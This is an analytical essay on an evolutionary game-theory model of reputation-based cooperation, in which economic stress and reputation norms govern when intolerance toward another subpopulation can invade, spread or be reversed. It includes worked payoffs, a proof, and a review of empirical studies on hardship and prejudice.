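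### How much hardship does invasion require?

Using the Stern Judging condition, one can calculate the failure rate above which intolerant mutants can invade:

| Benefit divided by cost | A is tiny | A is 10% | A is 30% | A is 50% | A is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 20% | 31% | 50% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 38% | 51% | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 71% | 80% | 87% | 96% |

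If help is worth twice its cost, more than half of all attempts must fail before intolerance can invade even the smallest subpopulation. If A and B are equal in size, more than three quarters must fail. The first column applies to all six strategies in Groups I and II and, by the argument above, gives the minimum for subpopulations of any size.

These rates are hard to reconcile with reading ε as economic stress. If a recession raised the share of attempts to help that fail from 1% to 10%, intolerant individuals still could not invade at any ratio in the table. Under Stern Judging, help succeeds in 98% of all meetings when 1% of attempts fail but in only a quarter when 60% fail, so cooperation has largely collapsed before the first intolerant person gains anything.

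The required failure rate is much lower when the benefit of help only slightly exceeds its cost. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.2, intolerance can enter a subpopulation of 10% once a fifth of attempts fail. It is uncertain whether hardship pushes the ratio down that far. A poor donor loses more by giving away a meal than a rich one does, but a hungry recipient also gains more from it. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta do not model how hardship would change either the benefit or the cost.

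The model also spreads failure evenly. Each attempt fails independently with the same probability, so someone who could not afford to help yesterday is as likely as anyone else to manage it today. Lasting poverty would instead give some people bad reputations again and again through no fault of their own. (Martinez-Vaquero's 2023 model lets the two subpopulations differ in stress, though not the individuals within them.)

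Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also suggest that ε could stand for the probability that others discover someone who secretly cheats, rather than for scarcity. On this reading, intolerance spreads more easily in a society with a lot of known fraud. Both interpretations fit the mathematics equally well, because anything that makes refusals common has the same effect.

### Comparison with real intolerance

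Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta think their results agree with evidence that economic stress leads to intolerance. They cite survey research on political tolerance, studies of the lynching of Black Americans, and the rise of fascism and anti-Semitism in Germany between the world wars. The evidence is more divided than this suggests, and much of it concerns situations unlike the one in the model.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta cite Gibson's *Becoming tolerant* (2002) for the statement that economic stress is one of the main predictors of intolerance. Gibson interviewed a national sample of Russians in 1996 and 1998 about their tolerance of political enemies. Their perceptions of the economy and the political system both helped sustain their sense that these enemies were a threat, and worsening crime was especially important. The study therefore supports an indirect role for the economy, and it concerns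 hostility to political enemies rather than to a visibly different group.

Hovland and Sears reported in 1940 that lynchings in the American South rose when cotton prices and the wider economy fell. Green, Glaser and Rich tested whether this finding held up in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing* (1998). An earlier reanalysis had found a correlation of −0.42 between the logarithm of the number of lynchings and an index of national economic performance for 1882 to 1930. They reproduced this correlation, but it shrank to −0.22 when they left out the last ten years and to −0.13 when they extended the series to 1938. If the finding held, lynchings should have surged during the Great Depression, but they fell from 20 in 1930 to 12 in 1931, while output per person fell by 8.5%, and to 6 in 1932, when output fell by another 15.4%. Green, Glaser and Rich also found no robust link between unemployment and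 hate crime in nine years of monthly data from New York City.

Later evidence from the South is mixed. *Lynchings, labour, and cotton in the US south* (2017) used new data and confirmed much of an older argument that lynchings arose from economic competition between Black and white cotton workers. But *When Coercive Economies Fail*, by Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith, found that fewer lynchings followed the arrival of the boll weevil, an insect that caused a severe economic shock by disrupting cotton production across the region between 1892 and 1922.

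The German case has stronger support. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, compared places more and less exposed to the bank at the centre of Germany's 1931 banking crisis. Votes for the Nazis rose more where the bank's failure did more damage, and the effect was larger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism. Comparing places within one country makes it easier to separate the effect of the crisis from everything else happening in Germany. The finding about history also points to a gap in the model, in which all tolerant populations with the same parameters respond to stress in the same way.

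Hiring discrimination is closer to the refusals in the model than violence or elections are, since an employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of their group refuses them something of value. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, reanalysed experiments in which researchers had sent employers about 1.4 million fictitious applications. Discrimination against ethnic minorities rose with unemployment in Western Europe, but racial discrimination in North America showed no systematic relation to the state of the labour market.

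Studies of attitudes are also mixed. *Racial prejudice and labour market penalties during economic downturns* links a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment to a four-point rise in self-reported racial prejudice, driven by high-skilled, middle-aged working men. *Reexamining the Link Between Economic Downturns and Racial Antipathy* (2018) notes that most recent studies had found no such effect, but that most past research had looked at hate crimes, which are rare and extreme. Using subtler measures, it found that prejudice against Black people rises in recessions. Berggren, Bergh and Nilsson (2025), in *Periods of uncertainty are linked to greater acceptance of minorities*, found greater tolerance of Muslims and Jews in uncertain times. However, *Economic or Political Uncertainty in Early Life Reduces Later Tolerance*, by the same researchers, found that people who live through uncertainty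 in childhood or early adulthood are less tolerant later. Uncertainty is not the same as poverty, but the contrast suggests that the timing of hardship may matter as well as its severity. The 2014 model does not include timing, because it compares settled populations at different constant levels of stress.

Even a firm link between hardship and intolerance would be weak evidence for this particular model, because a different group became intolerant in the historical cases. In the model, intolerance begins most easily in a minority, whose members turn against the majority. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta present this as a prediction for others to test. But in the American South and in Germany, the victims belonged to the minority. Under Stern Judging, even with a benefit as low as 1.2 times the cost, intolerance could enter a subpopulation that made up 99% of the population only if more than 99%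 of attempts to help failed. The model therefore gives almost no reason to expect a majority to turn against a minority, as happened in its main historical examples.

Other explanations also predict that intolerance grows in hard times. Lippens explains the hiring results by the cost of prejudice to employers, not by reputation. When many people are looking for work, an employer who turns down a good minority applicant can easily find someone else. In the evolutionary model in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022), people decide whether to cooperate with someone based on their beliefs about that person's group, and a sudden economic crisis can make stereotypes more common and more negative. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure two things specific to the 2014 model: whether, in hard times, people lose less help from others by refusing to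 help outsiders, and whether members of small groups start refusing first.

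## Why do two of the eight strategies keep intolerance out at every parameter value?

Under IIIa and IIIb, a person with a bad reputation can restore it only by helping someone good. An intolerant person refuses everyone in the other subpopulation, good or bad, so she spends more time with a bad reputation than the tolerant residents do. Nobody helps her during that time, and she always earns less than they do.

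### The 2014 result

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that intolerant mutants cannot invade a fully tolerant population that follows IIIa or IIIb. This holds for every failure rate ε, every subpopulation share *y* and every benefit *b* above the cost *c*. Under the other six strategies, intolerant mutants can always invade a small enough subpopulation if the failure rate is high enough.

The numerical maps for IIIa and IIIb show no region where intolerance can invade a tolerant population. But each map covers only one ratio of *b* to *c*, so a claim about every parameter value needs a general argument.

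Under Group III strategies, intolerance can still spread to a tolerant minority if the other subpopulation is already intolerant. Martinez-Vaquero's later claim that these strategies resist intolerance "under any circumstance" is therefore too broad.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta explain the resistance by the single route back to a good reputation, and describe these strategies as "less prone to forgive". Suppose Ines, the intolerant member of A from the earlier examples, lives in a population where A makes up a tenth and 30% of attempts to help fail. In 63% of her turns as a donor, she meets a good member of B, refuses to help and is bad afterwards. She meets a good member of A in only 7% of her turns, and even if she tried to help every time, she would succeed in only 4.9% of her turns. Under Stern Judging, she would also become good whenever she refused a bad person, which would happen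 in about 21% of her turns, counting only her meetings with members of B.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Group III residents also suffer from the severe rule, and when help often fails they earn very little. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.6, a resident earns only 0.16, and it is not obvious that no mutant could do better.

### A proof

The following proof is not in the 2014 paper, but it uses only its assumptions. It compares the help a mutant gives with the help she receives. Let *R* be the probability that, as a donor, she successfully helps someone the residents consider good.

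1. Let *w* be the share of time during which residents consider the mutant good. After a turn as a donor, she can be good for only two reasons. Either she has just helped a good person, which has probability *R*, or she was already good and met a bad person, which has probability (1 − *g*)*w*. Under IIIb, she may lose her good name in the second case by helping. So *w* is at most *R* + (1 − *g*)*w*, which means that it is at most *R*/*g*. In Group III, *g* is 1 − ε, so *w* is at most *R*/(1 − ε).
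2. Residents help only people they consider good, and they succeed with probability 1 − ε. The mutant therefore receives help with probability (1 − ε)*w*, which is at most *R*.
3. She pays *c* each time she helps a good person, and perhaps also for helping bad ones. Her payoff is therefore at most (*b* − *c*)*R*.
4. A tolerant resident tries to help every good person she meets, so her *R* is (1 − ε)*g* = (1 − ε)². Nobody can have a higher one. She never helps anyone bad, and her payoff is exactly (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)².
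5. Tolerant residents ignore the labels, so good people are equally common in A and B. An intolerant mutant from A refuses all those in B, which leaves her with an *R* of at most *y*(1 − ε)². She earns at most the fraction *y* of a resident's payoff.

If A is a tenth of the population, an intolerant mutant in A can earn at most a tenth of what the tolerant residents earn. For a mutant in B, the maximum fraction is 1 − *y*. Either mutant therefore earns less than the residents as long as both subpopulations exist and *b* is greater than *c*.

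The second step explains why the failure rate doesn't matter. A Group III mutant cannot receive more help than she gives to good people. More failures reduce both the help she gives and the help she receives, but they never let her receive help without giving any.

The proof does not use the mutant's own opinions, so Ines's rules for judging her own people do not affect whether she can invade. The limit of (*b* − *c*)*R* applies to every rare mutant, whatever her morality. For an unconditional defector, *R* is zero, so she earns nothing. Resistance to intolerance is therefore one case of a more general resistance, and the 2014 result does not depend on how the model defines intolerance.

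The proof requires residents to see every act and agree about it, and mutants to be rare enough to meet only residents. It also assumes that the population starts from its usual state, in which a share 1 − ε of people are good. In the unstable state where everyone is bad, residents earn nothing either.

### What the mutant actually earns

The limit in the proof is generous, because it assumes that Ines helps every good member of A and nobody else. In reality she chooses whom to help by her own opinions, which often differ from those of the residents. Solving the 2014 equations for IIIa with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 gives these payoffs:

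| Attempts that fail | Size of A | Intolerant mutant's payoff | Limit from the proof | Tolerant resident's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −0.004 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 10% | −0.013 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.034 | 0.080 | 0.16 |

In three of the four cases, Ines would do better if she never helped anyone. When 60% of attempts fail and A is a tenth of the population, she approves of 78% of A's members, mostly because they have failed to help people from B. Of the people she approves of, the residents consider only 30% good. Each time she helps one of the other 70%, she loses *c* and her reputation does not improve.

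With equal subpopulations and 30% failures, however, an intolerant mutant earns slightly more than a defector, who gets nothing. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's claim that intolerance earns more than unconditional defection can therefore be true in Group III, although it is false for Groups I and II. Neither mutant can invade Group III, because both earn far less than the residents.

### What an act of help is worth

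The same calculation shows where Groups I and II are vulnerable. Consider a mutant who helps only people in good standing and succeeds with probability *R* per turn as a donor. In Group III her payoff is (*b* − *c*)*R*. In Groups I and II it is

*b*(1 − ε)(1 − *g*) + [*b*(1 − ε) − *c*]*R*.

The first term is what she earns without helping anyone, which is the defector's payoff calculated earlier. She earns it because refusing bad recipients restores her good reputation in Group II, and because bad residents help her in Group I.

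The second term is what she gains by helping. Each successful act of help to a good person brings back *b*(1 − ε) on average and costs her *c*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the amounts are:

| | Payoff without helping, ε = 0.3 | Net gain per act of help, ε = 0.3 | Payoff without helping, ε = 0.6 | Net gain per act of help, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 0.342 | 0.4 | 0.361 | −0.2 |
| Group II | 0.323 | 0.4 | 0.300 | −0.2 |
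| Group III | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 60% failures, a mutant in Group I or II loses 0.2 on average each time she helps, so she seems to gain from any strategy that makes her help less often, including intolerance. In Group III, each act of help still brings a net gain of 1, and a mutant who refuses to help a whole subpopulation loses those gains.

Helping keeps its value in Group III because a good reputation lasts longer there. Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm "sticky" when people take a long time to recover from a bad reputation, and they show that stickiness makes a good reputation more valuable. In Group II, observers assign a donor's reputation afresh after each of her turns as a donor, so a good reputation lasts for one turn as a recipient on average and is worth the *b*(1 − ε) found earlier.

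In Group III, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps her current reputation, whether good or bad. Her reputation is reassessed only when she meets a good recipient, which happens in a share 1 − ε of meetings. A good reputation therefore lasts, on average, for 1/(1 − ε) turns as a recipient. If 60% of attempts to help fail, each turn brings help only 40% of the time, but the reputation lasts for two and a half turns. The expected return is one act of help, worth *b*, the same as if help never failed.

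Glynatsi and colleagues' equations give these same values for Groups II and III when action errors are the only errors. Someone who follows the whole Group I strategy also helps bad people when she is bad herself. For her, their formula gives about 1.33 at ε = 0.3, compared with 1.4 from *b*(1 − ε). But her value falls below *c* at the same failure rate as in Group II, so the two groups share a threshold.

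### Is general harshness the cause?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's prediction about societies with "a stricter ethics" doesn't fit the eight strategies if it refers to harshness in general.

Each assessment rule contains eight verdicts. IIIa, Ib and Stern Judging (IId) each have four bad ones, yet intolerance can invade Ib and Stern Judging, so the number of bad verdicts alone does not explain why IIIa keeps intolerance out. A good donor who helps a bad person becomes bad under Stern Judging but stays good under IIIa.

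Judging people harshly for helping the bad leaves only smaller minorities open to intolerance, as the earlier comparison of Simple Standing and Stern Judging showed. But it does not change the failure rate at which a population first becomes vulnerable. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same pattern for mutants without labels. They compared residents with the fifteen possible rival action rules and found that deviators lose more under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing, but the two norms become unstable at exactly the same ratio of benefit to cost.

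The two strategies keep intolerance out because a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever she does. Unlike in Group II, she can't clear her name without helping someone, and unlike in Group I, bad residents have no reason to help her.

Rules of this kind can look either strict or lenient. Sasaki and colleagues call IIIa Strict Standing, and Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta use its group as their example of a strict ethics. Yet Sasaki and colleagues describe Staying, a closely related norm, as loosely applied, because observers suspend judgment whenever the recipient is bad. Both descriptions fit, because ignoring how people treat bad recipients makes it harder for a bad person to regain a good reputation and easier for a good person to keep one.

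Extending the severity to good donors would end cooperation. Under a norm called Shunning, observers condemn every donor who meets a bad recipient, whether she helps or refuses. A donor is then good only if she successfully helps a good person, so the equation for the share of good people becomes *g* = (1 − ε)*g*. If help ever fails, the only solution is *g* = 0, and cooperation dies out. The same would happen if bad people could not recover even by helping someone good, because good people would become bad when their attempts to help failed and would stay bad.

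To test the prediction in real societies, researchers would therefore have to measure whether people with a bad reputation can repair it by shunning, or by helping, others with a bad reputation. A measure of strictness alone would be too general.

### The cost in lost cooperation

Group III resists intolerance by keeping people in bad standing for longer, and most of those people are tolerant residents whose help failed. In the earlier example with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.3, the residents' payoffs are 0.571 in Group I, 0.538 in Group II and 0.490 in Group III, which means that about 57, 54 and 49 of every hundred meetings end in help.

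A Group II resident earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and a Group III resident earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)². The second payoff is (1 − ε²) times the first, so Group III achieves a fraction ε² less cooperation than Group II. The loss is 1% when a tenth of attempts fail, 9% when three tenths fail and 25% when half fail.

When errors are rare, a strategy's group makes almost no difference to the population's payoff. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta calculated in 2013 that, at an error rate of 0.01, populations earn 0.9902 of the maximum payoff with Group I strategies, 0.9901 with Group II and 0.9900 with Group III.

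The loss comes from slower recovery. At ε = 0.3, a bad person in Group II becomes good after an average of 1.3 turns as a donor. In Group III she needs about two turns, because she must first meet a good person and then succeed in helping. Until then she gets no help, though she is as tolerant and willing to help as everyone else.

Whether the protection justifies the lost cooperation depends on how often attempts fail. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, Groups I and II also keep out rare intolerant mutants and defectors until half of all attempts fail, so below that rate a Group III population gives up cooperation for protection it doesn't yet need. The comparison is harder at higher rates. At ε = 0.6, for example, Group II residents would still earn 0.25 if nobody invaded, compared with 0.16 in Group III, but invaders would do better than the residents and begin to spread. The model doesn't give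 the payoffs after that.

The model also gives no reason to expect a population to adopt Group III before it needs protection from intolerance. In every setting that Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested in 2013, with error rates up to 0.1, each of the leading eight resisted all the others. So if a few people switched from Stern Judging to IIIa while conditions were good, their morality would not spread, even if it would protect everyone later.

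### Staying against common free riders

The proof applies only when mutants are rare. Sasaki and colleagues tested a norm called Staying against defectors who may already be common. Glynatsi and colleagues use the name Staying for IIIa, but Sasaki and colleagues proposed it as a separate norm that can lead to the same reputations as IIIa. The Sasaki model has no labels or intolerance, so it is a separate test of whether rules of this kind protect cooperation.

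Sasaki and colleagues modeled a very large population of unconditional helpers, unconditional defectors and discriminators. All discriminators share the same opinions. Each type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. They compared five norms the discriminators might use: Staying, image scoring, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning. The model includes both action errors (ε) and assessment errors (μ).

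Under all five norms, a population of defectors resists discriminators if there are too few of them. Above a certain share, discriminators earn more than defectors and take over. Sasaki and colleagues derived this share as

μ*c*/[(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)(*b* − *c*)] under Staying, and

*c*/[(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)*b*] under the other four norms.

With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and both error rates at 0.01, the formulas give about 2% under Staying and 69% under each of the others. (The paper gives 66% for the second figure, closer to the error-free value, *c*/*b*.) Staying needs fewer discriminators than the other norms whenever μ is below 1 − *c*/*b*, which is one third in this example.

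When nearly everyone is a defector, Staying keeps bad defectors bad and good discriminators good, so the few discriminators can find and help one another. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, defectors in such a population become good by refusing each other, and then receive help from the discriminators. Under image scoring and Shunning, discriminators become bad by refusing defectors, and then refuse each other.

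If observers make no errors, a discriminator's advantage over a defector under Staying is

(1 − ε)²(*b* − *c*)*z*,

where *z* is the share of discriminators. This is positive at every *z* above zero, so discriminators spread from any starting share, however small. The factor *b* − *c* appears for the same reason as in the proof: a defector cannot get help without giving it, and a discriminator gets back as much as she gives. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the advantage is negative until discriminators make up at least *c*/[(1 − ε)*b*] of the population.

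Unconditional helpers do not change this result. Under Staying they have the same reputation as discriminators, but their payoffs are lower because they also help bad people, which brings them no benefit. Discriminators therefore displace them, and Staying avoids the weakness that unconditional helpers create under image scoring.

Staying and IIIa match exactly only when observers make no errors. Under Staying, observers who see a bad recipient don't judge the donor, so they cannot misjudge her. Under IIIa as Ohtsuki and Iwasa defined it, observers judge her again and are supposed to assign the reputation she already had, but they may make an error. In a population of defectors with μ = 0.01, 1% have a good reputation under Staying, compared with about 9% under IIIa.

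Repeating the calculation for IIIa with these extra errors raises the share of discriminators needed from 2% to about 12%. This is still far below 69%, so IIIa keeps its advantage over the other norms, but the 2% figure is so low largely because observers decline to judge. Sasaki and colleagues also see a practical benefit in abstaining, since observers who ignore what happens to bad recipients have less to watch, remember and pass on.

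## Can intolerance spread further once one subpopulation has it, and can tolerance return?

Under the six strategies of Groups I and II, intolerance is easier to start than to undo. An intolerant majority can convert the rest of the population, and once both subpopulations are intolerant, no change in the failure rate or in the value of help brings tolerance back. Group III strategies resist intolerance better, but they resist it completely only while the whole population is still fully tolerant.

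Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta label each scenario with three letters, T for tolerant and I for intolerant. The letter on its own side of a bar is the mutant, and the other two are the residents of A and B, in that order. The invasion covered so far is I|TT, in which intolerant mutants enter A while everyone is tolerant. Three others remain:

- **T|IT:** A is already intolerant, B is tolerant, and a few members of A turn tolerant.
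- **IT|I:** A is intolerant, B is tolerant, and a few members of B turn intolerant.
- **T|II:** both subpopulations are intolerant, and a few members of A turn tolerant. When the mutants belong to B, this becomes II|T.

The paper answers these questions with numerical maps. The payoffs and thresholds below come from solving its equations for single strategies, usually Stern Judging, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 unless stated otherwise.

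### Tolerance returning to one subpopulation

In Groups I and II, tolerant mutants can re-enter A only if A is a minority. Under Stern Judging, for example, suppose A is a tenth of the population and 40% of attempts to help fail. The tolerant members of B consider 29% of A's intolerant members good. If a member of A turns tolerant, they consider her good 73% of the time, a gain of 44 percentage points. Members of A condemn her for helping B, so the share of the time they consider her good falls by 44 points, from 96% to 53% after rounding. But they are only a tenth of the population, so the gain among B matters more.

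The gain and the loss are equal at every failure rate and every size of A. Turning tolerant therefore brings her more help only if she meets members of B more often than members of A. For the change to benefit her, the extra help must also be worth more than what she gives up to help B.

In this example, tolerance returns when fewer than about 49% of attempts fail, while intolerance can enter a tolerant population only when more than 55% fail. Between these figures neither can invade, so the population keeps the attitude it already has. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found the same separation in all six strategies, so tolerance can return only after the conditions that let intolerance in have improved.

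### Intolerance spreading to the second subpopulation

Once A is intolerant, a member of B can expect help only from other members of B. In Group II, this makes a good reputation worth *b*(1 − ε)(1 − *y*). As long as that value exceeds *c*, no mutant in B can do better than the tolerant strategy. If A is large, the value falls below *c* even when help rarely fails. This happens once A makes up half the population if *b* is twice *c*, or two thirds if *b* is three times *c*.

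When A is intolerant and makes up 70% of the population, with a failure rate of only 10%, a tolerant member of B earns 0.200 under Stern Judging, and one who turns intolerant earns 0.234. Tolerant members of B have seen members of A refuse good people, so they consider only a tenth of A good and already refuse the rest. A member of B who turns intolerant refuses that tenth too, and saves the cost of helping them.

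Intolerance could not have started in A at a failure rate of 10%, so A must have turned intolerant under other conditions or for reasons outside the model. Both invasions can succeed without a change in conditions only if the failure rate is very high. If A is 30% of the population, intolerance can enter A above a failure rate of 67% and then B above about 80%.

### Why full intolerance doesn't reverse

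Suppose Tom, the tolerant member of A from the earlier example, is the only tolerant person left. He helps Bruno, a member of B, which lowers his own payoff by *c*. Bruno's people judge Tom bad because he belongs to A, and none of them will ever help him. Ines and the rest of A judge him bad because he helped Bruno, so he also loses their help, which was the only help he could have had.

Under Stern Judging, Tom considers exactly half of each subpopulation good, whatever the failure rate and the sizes of the groups. He therefore tries to help half of everyone he meets, while his neighbours spend nothing on B. The payoffs are:

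| Attempts that fail | Resident, A is 10% | Tom, A is 10% | Resident, A is 50% | Tom, A is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.099 | −0.395 | 0.493 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.068 | −0.263 | 0.304 | 0.014 |
| 60% | 0.038 | −0.141 | 0.154 | 0.028 |

Tom falls further behind his neighbours as conditions improve. When fewer attempts to help fail, he more often gives help that nobody returns, and his own people see him do it more often. A higher *b* widens the gap because the help that A withdraws from him is worth more. For Stern Judging, the algebra shows that he earns less than the residents at every ε and *y* as long as *b* exceeds *c*.

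Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta report this result for all six strategies, and Martinez-Vaquero found that it still holds when one subpopulation suffers more stress than the other. In slides for a talk on the model, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta make the weaker claim that intolerance is difficult to eradicate once it appears.

A model without reputations gives a similar result. In *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2018) let people choose between dealing with their own group, which is safer, and dealing with outsiders, which pays more when it succeeds. Success with an outsider depends partly on whether that outsider is willing to deal with other groups. In a declining economy people turn to their own group, because a failed deal could push them into insolvency. When the economy recovers they stay there, because outsiders won't respond to anyone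 who approaches them. Everyone would be better off if all switched together, but nobody gains by switching alone, so Stewart and colleagues conclude that recovery would need coordination.

Unlike Groups I and II, populations in that model can escape polarization when conditions become desperate, because a risky deal with an outsider may then be the only way back to solvency. In simulations in *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (2021), a severe economic shock moved a highly polarized population to low polarization, while populations in milder environments stayed polarized. In both models, though, a lone convert fares badly.

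### The exceptions in Group III

In Group III, tolerant mutants can re-enter a subpopulation that has become intolerant while the other remains tolerant. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that intolerant mutants can also invade a tolerant minority when the majority is already intolerant, though over a much narrower range of conditions than in Groups I and II.

The proof that Group III resists every rare mutant in a tolerant population relied on good people receiving help from everyone they met. This condition fails when the majority is intolerant. Suppose the intolerant subpopulation A makes up 90% of the population, 30% of attempts to help fail, and everyone follows IIIa. Members of A mostly meet and help each other, so tolerant members of B consider 57% of them good and keep trying to help them, but nobody in A helps B. A tolerant member of B therefore gets a payoff of −0.31. If she became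 intolerant, she would help only members of B, who make up a tenth of the population, and her payoff would be at least −0.07.

An intolerant minority cannot do this under IIIa. Its members refuse good people so often that tolerant observers come to consider all of them bad. The tolerant majority then stops helping them, and a good reputation among the majority is again worth the full *b*.

The other exception works in favour of tolerance. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta report that in a fully intolerant Group III population, tolerant mutants can invade the minority, and that the whole population might eventually become tolerant again. The equations for IIIa give these payoffs:

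| Attempts that fail | Size of A | Intolerant resident of A | Tolerant mutant in A | Unconditional defector in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.209 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.167 | 0.194 | 0.235 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.123 |

In these examples, tolerance can enter a minority only at the higher failure rate. It can also enter a majority, and at a 60% failure rate it enters only the majority. That doesn't fit the paper's description of an invasion through the minority, but it leads to the same hopeful outcome, because members of the 40% minority would gain by becoming tolerant if the 60% majority did.

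The tolerant mutant succeeds because she helps almost nobody. She has seen nearly everyone refuse to help good people, and under Group III they can regain a good reputation with her only by helping someone she considers good. She therefore considers almost everybody bad. With 80% failures and A at 30%, she tries to help 9% of the people she meets, while an intolerant resident tries to help 24%.

She loses little by helping less because intolerance has weakened the rule that protected Group III. Among intolerant people, someone with a bad reputation can also regain a good one by refusing to help an outsider, without giving anything up. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) describes the same side effect in a model where everyone agrees that refusing a designated outgroup is good. This makes it easier for members of the ingroup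 to keep a good reputation, but it also helps defectors keep one, since they refuse the outgroup along with everyone else.

Defectors earn more than both the tolerant mutants and the residents in every row of the table. They also earn more than residents in Groups I and II. Under Stern Judging, when A makes up a tenth of a fully intolerant population and the failure rate is 30%, a defector in A earns 0.126 and a resident 0.068. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested full intolerance only against tolerant mutants. Those mutants can't invade it in Groups I and II, but that doesn't make it stable against every strategy.

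### Making help to outsiders free

Changing ε or *b*/*c* cannot restore tolerance in Groups I and II, so Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also tried an outside incentive. An authority pays part of the cost of helping members of the other subpopulation, which lowers the donor's cost from *c* to *c*′. They examined the case where the authority pays the full cost (*c*′ = 0) for one strategy from each group, Ib and Stern Judging.

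If only members of A receive the subsidy, tolerance can enter A, and intolerance cannot return there while the payments last. But B stays intolerant. Its members still bear the full cost of helping A, so they face the same choice as in T|IT, where tolerance returns only to a minority and only under mild stress. The subsidy works on A only under stress too heavy for tolerance to return to B.

If both subpopulations receive the subsidy, each can become tolerant in turn, and new intolerant mutants then cannot invade. This can happen under some of the conditions that could also have turned a tolerant population fully intolerant. A partial subsidy would presumably work over a smaller range of conditions.

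Under Stern Judging, the first conversion to tolerance in a fully intolerant population succeeds under exactly the same condition that lets intolerance invade a tolerant population without subsidies. Fully subsidizing help to outsiders therefore converts people only when many attempts fail. If A is a tenth of the population, the failure rate must exceed 55%. At a failure rate of 30%, a subsidized convert earns 0.052 while her intolerant neighbours earn 0.068, because she loses too much help from her own group.

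She also gains nothing from the outsiders she helps, because they still refuse to help her. Her advantage under stress is that she approves of only half her own people and so helps them less than her neighbours do.

The shared condition also explains why the subsidy's effect ends when the payments stop. Wherever the subsidy can make the first converts, intolerance can invade again without it. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta conclude that incentives have a lasting effect only if economic conditions also improve. Under Stern Judging, the order matters too. The subsidy has to make converts while times are hard, and the economy has to improve before the payments stop. If the economy recovers first, the subsidy can no longer make the first converts.

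The experiment does not model who pays for the subsidy, even though the population needs it just when help is failing most often.

### Where an invasion ends

All of these results concern only the start of an invasion, not whether it ends in takeover or coexistence. The later scenarios T|IT and IT|I assume that every member of A is intolerant, so they apply only if the first invasion ended in a complete takeover. If it stopped with half of A intolerant, members of B would still receive some help from A and would have more reason to stay tolerant than in the IT|I calculation.

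The payoffs when A is entirely tolerant and when it is entirely intolerant partly indicate whether one strategy would take over or the two would coexist. If each could invade the other, neither could take over permanently and a mixture would be likely. In the 2014 model this never happens in Groups I and II, which makes takeover more plausible there but doesn't prove it, since a stable mixture could still exist between the extremes. Martinez-Vaquero found that each strategy could invade the other once the two subpopulations faced different levels of stress.

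The same restriction limits the claim that full intolerance cannot be undone. The calculation rules out recovery through isolated converts like Tom, who never meet anyone who shares their view, but it doesn't cover many people in both subpopulations becoming tolerant at once. These people could recognize each other's help as good and return it, which is the kind of coordination Stewart and colleagues think recovery requires. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta exclude simultaneous invasions by different types of mutant, so their model doesn't show how many people would have to change together.

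## What changes when one subpopulation is poorer?

In Groups I and II, inequality can let intolerant strategies invade a tolerant population even if overall stress stays the same. Martinez-Vaquero found this in the 2023 paper by giving the two subpopulations different action errors, ε_A and ε_B, instead of the single ε in the 2014 model. The subpopulation with the higher error is poorer in the sense that its members more often lack the means to help.

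### Measuring inequality

The overall failure rate is the average of the two, ε = *y*ε_A + (1 − *y*)ε_B. Martinez-Vaquero treats the ability to help as income, so A's income is *y*(1 − ε_A) and the whole population's is 1 − ε. The Gini coefficient is the standard measure of income inequality. With only two levels of income, it is the richer subpopulation's share of income minus its share of the population. Taking A as the reference gives

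*G* = *y*(1 − *y*)(ε_B − ε_A)/(1 − ε).

*G* is zero when the two are equally well off, positive when A is richer and negative when B is richer.

Suppose A makes up 30% of the population, 30% of all attempts to help fail, and *G* is 0.1. Then members of A fail in about 6.7% of their attempts (ε_A ≈ 0.067) and members of B in 40% (ε_B = 0.4). A, with 30% of the population, has 40% of the income.

Income in this sense never changes. Receiving a lot of help doesn't make someone better able to give it, so the model leaves out the possibility that being refused help makes a poor subpopulation poorer.

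### Martinez-Vaquero's results

Martinez-Vaquero mapped the invasions for one strategy from Group I (Ib) and one from Group II (IIb), with *b* twice *c*, and reports that:

- Rising inequality can let intolerance into a tolerant population that would resist it if everyone were equally well off.
- Inequality can also protect. Favouring the subpopulation targeted by intolerance can keep intolerance out, although for minorities that follow IIb this stops working once overall stress is high enough.
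- In a rich minority, intolerance can sometimes invade tolerance and tolerance can invade intolerance under the same conditions. The minority may then alternate between the two or settle into a mixture.
- Once one subpopulation is intolerant, the other almost always follows, especially if the intolerant one is the majority.

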